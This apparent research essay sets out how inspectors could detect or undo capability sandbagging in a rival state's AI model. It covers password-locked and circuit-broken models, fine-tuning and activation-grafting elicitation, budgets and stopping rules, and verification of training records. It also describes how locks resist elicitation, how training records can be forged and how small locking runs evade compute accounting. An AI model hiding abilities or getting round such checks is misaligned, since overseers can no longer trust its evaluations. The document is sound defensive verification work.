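A single demonstration of the right task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, yet the blue team still misjudged three of the five models. Lack of time explains much of this, but the gains were also hard to interpret. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on the science questions after one demonstration, and the comparison model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. An inspector cannot tell from a gain of that size whether the model had been holding back or had learned what kind of answer was expected.

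A tester can remove sandbagging by training every model until it performs as well as it can, without knowing which ones were holding back. To detect sandbagging, the tester has to work out whether a model's gains from training reflect hidden ability or ordinary improvement. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers rely on removal for now. The AI Security Institute's shorter account of the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, says detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. It adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

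Removal answers the more urgent question for state B, which is whether state A can get a forbidden ability. The agreement forbids a model that can carry out a serious attack on its own. If the submitted copy can do so after fine-tuning on one demonstration, state A can have that ability whenever it likes, whether or not it hid the ability deliberately. For this result to establish a violation, the agreement has to count abilities that brief fine-tuning brings out. Otherwise state A could reply that the model it submitted complied and that the inspectors built a different one.

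To accuse state A of deception, state B has to detect an ability that was already in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden abilities because they had put them there. They point out that with other models, it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning has revealed a hidden ability or restored one that had been removed. State B can reduce the doubt by giving the same training to a control, a model of similar general ability that is known to lack the skill. If the submitted copy gains 35 points and the control gains 10, 25 points remain unexplained.

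Those 25 points would still not measure how much state A had hidden. Oak gained about 35 points from a demonstration but only 13 from its password, so most of the gain from the demonstration went beyond what the lock was hiding. A large gain is therefore good evidence that something was locked, but it does not reliably show how much.

The demonstration can also give away the answer. After training on one game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won or drew almost every time, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves they had seen. A simulated network has the same weakness if its layout and passwords never change. The inspectors should demonstrate an attack on one network and test the model on another, so that it can't succeed by repeating a memorized route.

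### Changing a model's activity while it runs

If a lock depends on a few patterns in a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces), an inspector might open it by changing those activations directly, without training. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning worked on locked models but adding steering vectors to their activations did not.

Le, Tan and Williams-King revisited that result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). They recorded a locked model's activations with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1. They then ran the model without the password and replaced its activations *h* at a few chosen layers with

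*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

The term (*h* · *v*)*v* is the part of the activations that lies along *v*. The formula replaces it with *t*, the average value along *v* when the model performs honestly, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

Setting the value works better than pushing it because a push that stops short of the lock's threshold does almost nothing. In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from −28 to 68, then rose steeply.

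On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the accuracy the lock had removed, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. Grafting recovered more on a few models, but the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Its advantages are that it needs no training or correct answers and that it shows which layers the lock depends on. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. Recordings from school science questions could even unlock knowledge about hazardous biology.

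State B will have difficulty getting the honest half of each pair, because Le and colleagues produced it with the password, which the inspectors don't have. Their best attempt without a password recovered only about 28% of the lost accuracy on hazardous knowledge. They also tried a direction from another kind of sandbagging, which they found by telling a model to do badly. It recovered almost nothing when they applied it to a model locked by fine-tuning.

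*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes a more promising method for an inspector, which did not use the password on locked models. Attention heads carry information from one token to another in a language model. The researchers measured which heads tended to be active together when the model was performing honestly and when it was sandbagging. Some heads lost many of their connections during sandbagging. Switching those heads off recovered part of the hidden ability and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

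The strongest version also trains a small correction to each of these heads on correct demonstrations. It leaves the original weights unchanged but needs the same training data as fine-tuning. On models prompted to underperform, it beat fine-tuning on every test, sometimes by only a fraction of a point. The next table gives its accuracy on four locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, all versions of Mistral. Two of them were also circuit-broken, meaning they had been trained further so that their internal activity was scrambled whenever the password was missing.

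| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Trained correction to selected heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

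The correction clearly beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but so did putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes a few minutes. Fine-tuning may also have been at its weakest here. The hidden ability was answering multiple-choice questions, the one task for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations, and the results varied widely from run to run. No method was best on all four models, so state B has reason to try several on the same copy, starting with those that take the least effort.

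Circuit-breaking is the closest these studies come to a lock hardened against fine-tuning, and the evidence on it conflicts. Fine-tuning worked well on one of the circuit-broken models in the table and poorly on the other. When Le and colleagues built their own, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy and grafting made the model slightly worse, although the password still restored nearly all of it. They explain that the scrambling repeats at every layer, so later layers undo any fixed change an inspector makes in an earlier one.

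They also found that checking only which answer letter a model prefers can overstate how much capability has been recovered. By that measure, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy on a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the meaningful recovery was 35%. An inspector testing for hacking ability should judge whole attempts, because a model that picks the right letter but can't write a sensible command is no use to an attacker.

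Tan and colleagues completely unlocked circuit-broken models. They saved the internal record that a model makes when it reads its password, then played it back while the model answered questions without the password. A record made from a wrong password of the same format worked just as well. The team proved that playing back a record has the same effect as typing the string into the prompt, so this result shows a weakness in the locks, which accepted any string that looked roughly right. State B can easily try common password formats, but it could hardly have guessed Oak's indentation.

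Almost all of this work used multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, grafting recovered at least 92% of the lost performance in three models specialized for code but only 39% in a general-purpose model, whose ordinary output also got worse. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can restore a skill that takes hundreds of steps.

### Skills the inspectors cannot demonstrate

The good demonstrations in these experiments came mostly from stronger models. Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-4, and the auditing game used a Claude model. State B can get demonstrations this good only if its own models or experts can do what state A's model may be hiding. If state A is ahead, the inspectors may have only weak demonstrations, and the model will probably not show its full ability.

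State B might get around this by training the model on demonstrations of easier tasks. In the mathematics experiments, training on problems of one difficulty unlocked the others, so training on moderately hard attacks might bring out skill at harder ones. But the locks in those experiments covered every level of difficulty. Oak is a warning that if state A locks only the most advanced attacks, this training could produce a model that hacks only at the level of state B's demonstrations and appears to have no hidden skill left.

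Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it is usually much easier to confirm that an attacker got in than to work out how to get in. But some locked models have resisted it, and it needs occasional successes to start from. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities well in today's models but may be unreliable when those abilities exceed what human demonstrators can show.

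The agreement between A and B is one of the easier cases, because skilled human teams do carry out serious cyberattacks from start to finish, and state B's security services could record some on test networks. Turning the recordings into training examples would take care. A human hacker's notes leave out much of the reasoning, and a model might struggle to imitate them, as the models did with the reference explanations of code errors. State B would probably do better to have one of its own models carry out the attack while an expert corrects it, and to use that transcript as the demonstration.

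## Setting the elicitation budget and stating the result

If fine-tuning brings out a forbidden hacking skill, state B has a clear result. If it doesn't, the inspectors have to show how hard they tried, because a weak attempt would also fail on a model with a well-hidden skill.

An elicitation budget consists of demonstrations, training tokens, computing power, trials of different training settings, staff hours and calendar time. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the blue team could train on up to sixteen demonstrations but ran out of time before using any on Oak's hacking puzzles.

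### Sizing the budget to the threat

A developer that plans to release a model openly can decide how extensive its tests should be by considering who might misuse the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain all the weights, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. State A is stronger than any of these because it is the developer.

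State B should therefore use at least as many resources as state A would need to reopen the capability. State A needs none if it uses the password, so a more useful baseline is what someone with good demonstrations and knowledge of how state A hardened the copy would need to restore the capability by fine-tuning. The inspectors don't know how the copy was hardened, so they should add a margin to that baseline.

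They can't observe state A's cost, but they can estimate it. One team in state B would lock and harden several copies of a similar model, and another would try to open them without knowing the methods. If the most resistant copy takes *b* training tokens to open, the inspectors would set the length of each run at

*D* = *m* · *b*

where the margin *m* allows for hardening better than state B's own. If *b* is 30 million tokens and *m* is 10, each run uses 300 million tokens. That is about the length of the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, and far more than most defenses added after pretraining have withstood. No experiment shows that a margin of ten is enough, however, so the two states would have to settle on a figure by judgment.

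### What the computing power costs

By the rule of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active weights (those it uses for each token) on 300 million tokens takes

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

Suppose the inspectors try 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did in TamperBench, in each of ten domains. The domains could be ten kinds of hacking, since a lock may cover only one. The 400 runs take 7.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Pretraining the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the search takes 0.6% as much compute as pretraining.

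The number of weights cancels out of this comparison, leaving

share = trials × domains × tokens per run / pretraining tokens

The share therefore grows in proportion to the length of the runs:

| Tokens per run | One run | 400 runs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6% |
| 3 billion | 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6% |
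| 30 billion | 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 60% |

Inspectors can make some runs long and keep the rest short. If they run 40 short trials in each domain and repeat the best four at ten times the length, the total is 1.2% of pretraining. They should also choose the settings for a few long runs at random, because the settings that look best early may not be the ones that eventually overcome hardening.

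O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, for a model with 6.9 billion weights. At the same speed per chip, the 400 short runs would take about 194,000 chip-hours, or eight days on 1,000 chips. Reinforcement learning also requires computing to generate attempts, at roughly two operations per weight per token. For example, 32,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take 6.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, more than three times as many as one short supervised run. A state with large data centers could supply this much computing.

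State A would have enough compute to prepare for it too. Simulating a full 300-million-token run in each of TAR's 750 training rounds would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, around 1% of pretraining compute. Nobody has shown that TAR works with such long simulated attacks, but the compute required wouldn't alone rule it out, which is another reason to include a margin.

### Experts, data and access

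People who can produce good demonstrations are likely to be scarcer than chips. Suppose an expert needs 16 hours to guide a model through a complete attack, correct its mistakes and check the record. Forty demonstrations in each of ten domains would then take 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. These experts probably already work for state B's security services, which may not want to release them or reveal their techniques in training data that state A might see.

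Secure access could take even longer to arrange. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes on-site evaluation as the preferred format but currently unfeasible. It also describes an intermediate level of access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. That would suit a guarded facility, but state A might control the opening hours and the supply of chips. If the inspectors' jobs could run for only eight hours a day, eight days of continuous computing would take 24 days. The agreement should guarantee chip-hours as well as days, and delays caused by the owner shouldn't count against the inspectors' time.

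Inspectors also need compute to run the trained model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) divides an attacker's compute between adapting a hacking agent and running it. Small amounts of compute brought large gains, and repeatedly refining the prompt could work better than making more attempts. An inspection that uses almost all its compute on fine-tuning and then gives each copy one short attempt could miss much of the model's ability.

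### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

If training raises the submitted copy's success rate on a simulated network from 5% to 60%, State A could say that the inspectors taught the model to hack. How plausible that is depends partly on the training method. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself, whereas reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do. A large gain from tightly constrained reinforcement learning is therefore harder to dismiss as teaching.

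A control gives more direct evidence. Here the control is a reference model without the skill, trained on the same data with the same settings. The table shows four possible pairs of learning curves, with invented success rates before training, after 1 million tokens and after 300 million.

| Submitted copy | Reference model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50%, 60% | 5%, 6%, 20% | The training mostly revealed a skill |
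| 5%, 6%, 20% | 5%, 6%, 20% | The training taught both models, or hardening made relearning as slow as learning |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 5%, 5% | The data or settings were not good enough to teach the skill |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 6%, 20% | Something in the submitted copy prevents it from learning |

When both curves stay flat, the inspectors need another control, a model that has the skill but that state B has locked. If the training unlocks this model within a few steps, the training can at least reveal a hidden skill, and the submitted copy's flat curve is some evidence that the copy doesn't have one. If the training doesn't unlock it, the inspectors have learned nothing about state A's model.

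It looks suspicious if fine-tuning improves the reference model's hacking but not the submitted copy's, because a model that merely lacks a skill should be able to learn it. But the two models might need different learning rates, so the inspectors should try several. They should also teach both models a harmless new skill for comparison. If the submitted copy learns that skill normally and still can't learn hacking, hardening is the likelier explanation, though this would not show that the copy can hack.

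The reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the models match. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models were nearly ideal pairs. State B can't make an equally close match for state A's model without state A's training data. Training a filtered model of similar size from scratch would take another 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far more than the fine-tuning, so state B would probably use an existing model or a smaller one.

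The reference model has to be as good at programming as state A's model, since related skills speed up learning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, report that first teaching a model a related skill reduced the information it needed to learn a new task by a factor of about 10 to 100. If state A's model programs much better than the reference, it might learn hacking much faster for that reason alone.

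Donoway and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, the inspectors record its loss *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>, which measures in bits how much the correct answer surprises it. After training, they measure the average loss *L*<sub>test</sub> on new examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = Σ (*ℓ*<sub>i</sub> − *L*<sub>test</sub>)

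Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. One has a loss of 2 on the first example, 0.6 on the second and 0.5 from then on, so its EDL is 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 bits. The other model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 750 bits. They end up equally good, but the first model probably had most of the skill already, since it absorbed so little from the data.

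Inspectors can repeat the training with larger and larger sets of examples and track the EDL per example. It falls from the start if the training reveals a skill, but may rise before it falls if the training teaches one. Models quickly learn the format of an answer whether or not they have the skill, which can obscure this pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. As a check, inspectors can shuffle the answers among the questions. The EDL should then drop to about zero, because the model has nothing general to learn.

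Related experiments support the distinction between revealing a skill and teaching one. *Bits That Count* reports that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, across several model families and kinds of task. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. State B could try the same on the submitted copy. If training a hundred weights made the model competent at hacking, state A could hardly claim that the skill was contained in those changes.

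Hardening might defeat this approach by slowing the recovery of a skill. A small EDL is therefore stronger evidence that a skill was hidden than a large EDL is that nothing was hidden. The measure also depends on the training settings, which must be the same for both models, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a similar test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with reinforcement learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

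The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. To train it in hacking, they then used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions. They used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They saved professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test, so that they would not choose the version that happened to score best on that test.

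After the hacking training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model. Neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

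Training helped more in biology, partly because the original model had refused many questions. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth, a test of practical laboratory knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on what appears to be the same test. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a gap of about one point in either direction is weak evidence of a real difference.

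Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and more pretraining might have supplied missing knowledge. The hacking results also come from a 2025 model, and newer models such as Kimi K3 can sometimes complete a simulated network attack.

The design is useful to state B, but its assumptions are too generous to the owner. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss itself and had no reason to look for a lock. State A, unlike OpenAI's imagined adversary, can train a model from scratch. State B can still analyze failures the way Wallace and colleagues did. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, which hacking data would not fix. If state A's copy made such mistakes only on hacking tasks and used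 tools well elsewhere, the inspectors should suspect a lock.

By November 2026, Tse and colleagues were recommending worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing any frontier model's weights. They explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, while tests that tamper with the weights give a tighter upper bound. That bound is still not exact, because a better attack could raise the result.

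### When to stop

The two states should agree on a stopping rule before the inspection starts. Otherwise state B could keep training until something happened, and state A could demand an end as soon as the early runs failed. If a trained copy passes the agreement's limit on new tasks, the inspectors can stop and use the controls to decide whether they revealed the skill or taught it. If no copy passes, they could stop once they have met four conditions:

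1. They have spent the agreed budget on every agreed method.
2. The same methods have opened all the locked and hardened models that state B built for practice, using no more than a tenth of that budget.
3. Doubling the length of the runs from half the budget to the full amount raised the best score by less than the test's margin of error.
4. The trained copies have kept their general ability.

The third condition would be unsafe alone, because a flat curve can still rise later. Donoway and colleagues compare some kinds of learning to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task requires *n* separate pieces of knowledge and each example supplies one at random, a model needs on average

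*n* · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

examples to see them all. For 100 hacking techniques, that is about 519 examples. A model that needs most of the techniques to complete an attack might show little progress after 200.

If the practice models stay locked, the inspectors should report that the inspection was inconclusive. They should also stop adding training once the reference model passes the limit, since the inspected model passing it too would no longer be evidence of hiding.

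### Wording the finding

The finding should take the form "no more than X on test T, after budget B with methods M". Each part needs a definition. For X, even a perfect record of failure leaves some uncertainty. If a copy fails all of *n* independent attempts, the inspectors can be 95% confident that its success rate is below

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

which is 9.5% for 30 attempts and 1% for 300. They should make these attempts on new tasks, because picking the best of 400 copies on the old ones partly rewards luck.

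A success rate of 1% may still be too high, because 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They note that so many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system. The agreement should therefore specify how many attempts its limit allows.

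The test definition also has to include a spending limit per attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model solved it for that amount or less in token spending. Success at hacking challenges rose steadily with spending, so a bound measured at $10 per attempt is weak evidence about performance at $1,000.

With invented figures, a complete finding might read:

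> The best trained version of the submitted copy failed all 300 attempts to complete a simulated network attack without human help. Each attempt was limited to 10 million tokens. We are 95% confident that this version's success rate under these conditions is no more than 1%. We trained the copy in 400 supervised runs of 300 million tokens and 20 reinforcement-learning runs of 32,000 attempts. This work used 400 expert demonstrations and took 9,000 staff hours over 14 weeks. The same methods unlocked all six models we had locked and hardened ourselves, with a tenth of this budget. This finding applies only to weights with the attached fingerprint and expires in six months.

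The 95% accounts only for chance in the final 300 attempts. It leaves out the possibility that state A hardened the model in a way that none of the methods could overcome, and nobody knows how to estimate how likely that is.

Several discoveries or later changes would void the finding:

- State A runs different weights, or adds adapters, steering vectors or tools that the inspectors did not test.
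- State A trains the model further. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, design or ability to use tools.
- State A learned the test tasks or the inspectors' methods in advance and could have trained against them.
- The inspectors find an error in their software, or the reference model turns out to have had the skill.
- Someone develops a method that opens a practice model the old methods could not, or gets a clearly better score from the same copy.
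- An attacker could afford more attempts, or more tokens per attempt, than the test allowed.

The expiry date accounts for improved methods that nobody reports to the inspectors. State B should keep the trained copies and test records in the guarded facility so that, when a better method appears, it can repeat the final test without redoing the whole search.

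## Demanding earlier checkpoints and training records

TAR, SEAM, SpecDef and password-locking all start from a model that already has the skill. If state A used one of them, an earlier version of its model could hack and was not yet locked. Developers routinely save checkpoints during training. If inspectors can fine-tune a checkpoint from before the lock, they can train it on their hacking demonstrations like any ordinary model, without having to defeat the hardening.

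The inspectors should ask for a series of checkpoints from throughout post-training, because a model may learn much of its hacking then. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining might be bad at hacking only because the model hadn't yet learned to use tools. With the full series, the inspectors can track the hacking score. If it rises along with the programming score and then collapses between two neighboring checkpoints while the programming score holds steady, they know roughly when state A added the lock.

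Earlier checkpoints don't help if the model never had the skill. If state A filtered hacking material out of the training data from the start, as *Deep Ignorance* did with biology, there is no unhardened checkpoint to find. A substitute model may also have complete and accurate records. In both cases, state A needs another model that can hack. Training that model takes a lot of computing power, so state B has to look for that training run.

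Even against a lock, the method works only if the checkpoint is genuine. State A could pass off a weaker model as an early version of the submitted one.

### Committing to the record in advance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues devised the basic way of checking a training record in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and reasoned that a thief would have the final weights but not the training history.

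The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. State A can therefore send state B the hash of a checkpoint without revealing the checkpoint, and can't swap in another file later. Adapted to an inspection, the procedure would run as follows:

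1. Before training, state A sends hashes of its training data, code and settings.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at agreed intervals and sends the hash of each.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighboring checkpoints.
4. State A brings the files for those segments into a facility that both sides trust, and the inspectors check them against the hashes.
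5. The inspectors repeat the training from the first checkpoint of each segment and compare the result with the second.

State A has to send the hashes before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose. If it trained the model before the agreement existed, there are no such hashes, and it may have had months to prepare a false record. The agreement also has to require state A to keep the files. Otherwise, state A could say it had deleted the old checkpoints to save space, since a single one can take up terabytes.

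Repeating a segment rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖)

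*W*<sub>*i*−1</sub> and *W*<sub>*i*</sub> are the owner's two checkpoints, and *Ŵ* is the result of the repeated training. The inspectors accept the segment if the error is below a tolerance *ε*. If a segment moves the weights a distance of 10 and *ε* is 0.05, the inspectors would accept a mismatch of up to about 0.5, so a short locking run that moved the weights by 0.4 could pass unnoticed. They can reduce the mismatch they have to accept by asking for more closely spaced checkpoints near the end of training.

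A stricter tolerance would produce more false alarms. If an honest segment has a 1% chance of failing the comparison, an inspector who checks 20 honest segments has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. The two states need to agree in advance on what happens after a failure, starting with a second attempt at the same segment.

The records also help inspectors interpret signs that are ambiguous in the weights alone. If inspectors find traces of training on hacking material, they can read that material in the records. Examples of refusals would support an innocent explanation, while thousands of deliberately clumsy attacks would not.

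### The chance of finding a forged segment

If state A has forged one segment out of *N* and the inspectors check *k* at random, they find it with probability

*k* / *N*

An inspector who randomly checks 20 of 1,000 segments has a 2% chance of catching a single false one. If *m* of *N* segments are false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the same 20 checks have an 88% chance of exposing a record with 100 false segments. Random checks are good at catching an owner who invented much of the history, but they are likely to miss a single false segment, which may be all a lock requires.

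The inspectors should always rerun the training segment that ends in the submitted weights, and as much of the rest of post-training as they can. If state A locked the model at the end and left this out of the record, rerunning the recorded training will produce the unlocked model instead of the submitted one. SpecDef would be even easier to spot, because no ordinary training segment changes the weights as much as it does.

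Repeating 20 of 1,000 equal pretraining segments takes 2% of the pretraining compute. For the example model with 100 billion active weights, that is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is more than three times as many as the 400 short fine-tuning runs in the elicitation budget use, but still within a state's means.

### Forged records and defenses against them

Jia and colleagues suggested repeating the segments with the largest weight changes, because a forger would probably have to make a large change to the weights somewhere. They also required the starting weights to pass a statistical test for randomness or come with a proof of their own, which creates a chain of trust back to the start of training. State B needs that chain because state A could otherwise start the record with a model it had already locked.

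Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it could take far less. Their forgeries worked under a range of verification settings. A forger who knows that the verifier will check the segments with the largest changes can influence which segments those are. An earlier attack exploited the verifier's tolerance for error by filling the record with checkpoints so close together that every step fell within it. Fang and colleagues found that this attack needed a high tolerance, such as a 10% deviation after 100 steps. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better theory of how deep learning models train.

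State A could also forge a training record more capably than a thief could, because it has the true record to edit and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data with this kind of opponent in mind. The method is meant to show what data produced a given set of weights, and they added two main defenses.

One of them ties the training run to the exact contents of the dataset. The owner hashes the data and uses the result to generate the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If state A later deletes the hacking material from the dataset it declares, the hash changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of the remaining examples. The real checkpoints then no longer fit the declared data. The random order also makes it hard to design training examples that push the weights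 toward a chosen target, because the owner doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches each example.

The other defense uses the fact that a model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

On average, this peaks at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained *d*, and then fades. Invented checkpoints show no such peak. The inspectors can run this test on 1% of the data in every segment, which together with the check on data order takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. They can then save the compute-heavy repetition for segments that look suspicious.

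Choi and colleagues tried several forgeries on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier text. When they invented checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the peaks in memorization disappeared. Undeclared data was harder to find, because an inspector can't test for text that the owner never mentioned. But when they secretly added 5% program code to the data for one segment, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the training for that segment exposed the mismatch.

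The remaining gaps could help an owner who wants to lock a model. Choi and colleagues write that their tests miss small changes to the weights and small amounts of extra data in a few segments, so they can't yet detect backdoors, which include password locks. Memorization is also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. And the defense based on data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training. These methods are much better at authenticating the long pretraining run than the short final stage in which an owner would add a lock. They are still useful to state B, because its inspectors want to fine-tune a genuine checkpoint from before that final stage.

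### Too little computing power to notice

A genuine record of one training run doesn't rule out other, undeclared runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find them by monitoring the chips. At random moments, built-in software on each chip would save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and record the snapshot's hash. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to supply a training record that explains every snapshot. States would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

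Locking a model takes far less computation than training one. In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 chips, each of which saves a snapshot about once every ten days. Inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month of its end. If state A locks a copy of its model in one day on eight of those chips, the chance that inspectors pick one of the eight that month, and that it saved a snapshot that day, is about 1 in 2,000. Shavit says the proposal doesn't cover small-scale training such as fine-tuning.

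Compute accounting can also miss such a small training run. Inspectors estimate how much work a data center's chips did, for example from their power use, and check that the declared work adds up to the total. Training the example model on 10 million tokens to lock it would take 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about half a millionth of the compute used for its pretraining. One modern chip at 40% of its top speed could do that many operations in about four hours, though a model this size would have to be spread over several chips. If the accounting is accurate to within 1% in a data center with 100,000 chips, work equivalent to the output of 1,000 chips could go undetected. Unlocking takes even less compute, since the owner only has to type a password, and Shavit notes that an owner can copy existing weights undetectably.

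State B doesn't have to catch the locking run, though, if it already has a genuine checkpoint from before that run. Undeclared training that improves the model is a more serious problem. State A could show the inspectors a checkpoint and then secretly train it to hack better. The inspectors can try similar training themselves, so they would want a compute budget at least as large as the amount the accounting could miss. A 1% error over 90 days could leave 1,000 chips unaccounted for, and these could perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the same 40% of top speed. This is a quarter of the example model's pretraining compute and more than 40 times the compute for the 400 short fine-tuning runs. The two states would need much more accurate accounting, or a much larger elicitation budget, before they could rule out this kind of secret improvement.

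### Re-running a rival's training

Baker and colleagues describe another kind of forgery. An owner could submit "training code" that doesn't train anything but copies prepared weights, hidden in the training data, into the model. Rerunning that segment would then reproduce the checkpoint perfectly. Inspectors could counter this by requiring the code to follow the standard steps of gradient descent and by replacing the owner's gradient calculation with their own. Baker and colleagues still describe the available checks as heuristics that a new attack might defeat.

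To repeat a segment closely, the inspectors may also need the same kind of chips that state A used, and they may not trust those chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a more recent working draft, proposes that a very simple device that state B trusts send the inputs to a fast chip that state B doesn't trust, without revealing the result state A claimed. The fast chip can't return the claimed result unless it does the calculation, so the simple device only has to compare the chip's answer with state A's.

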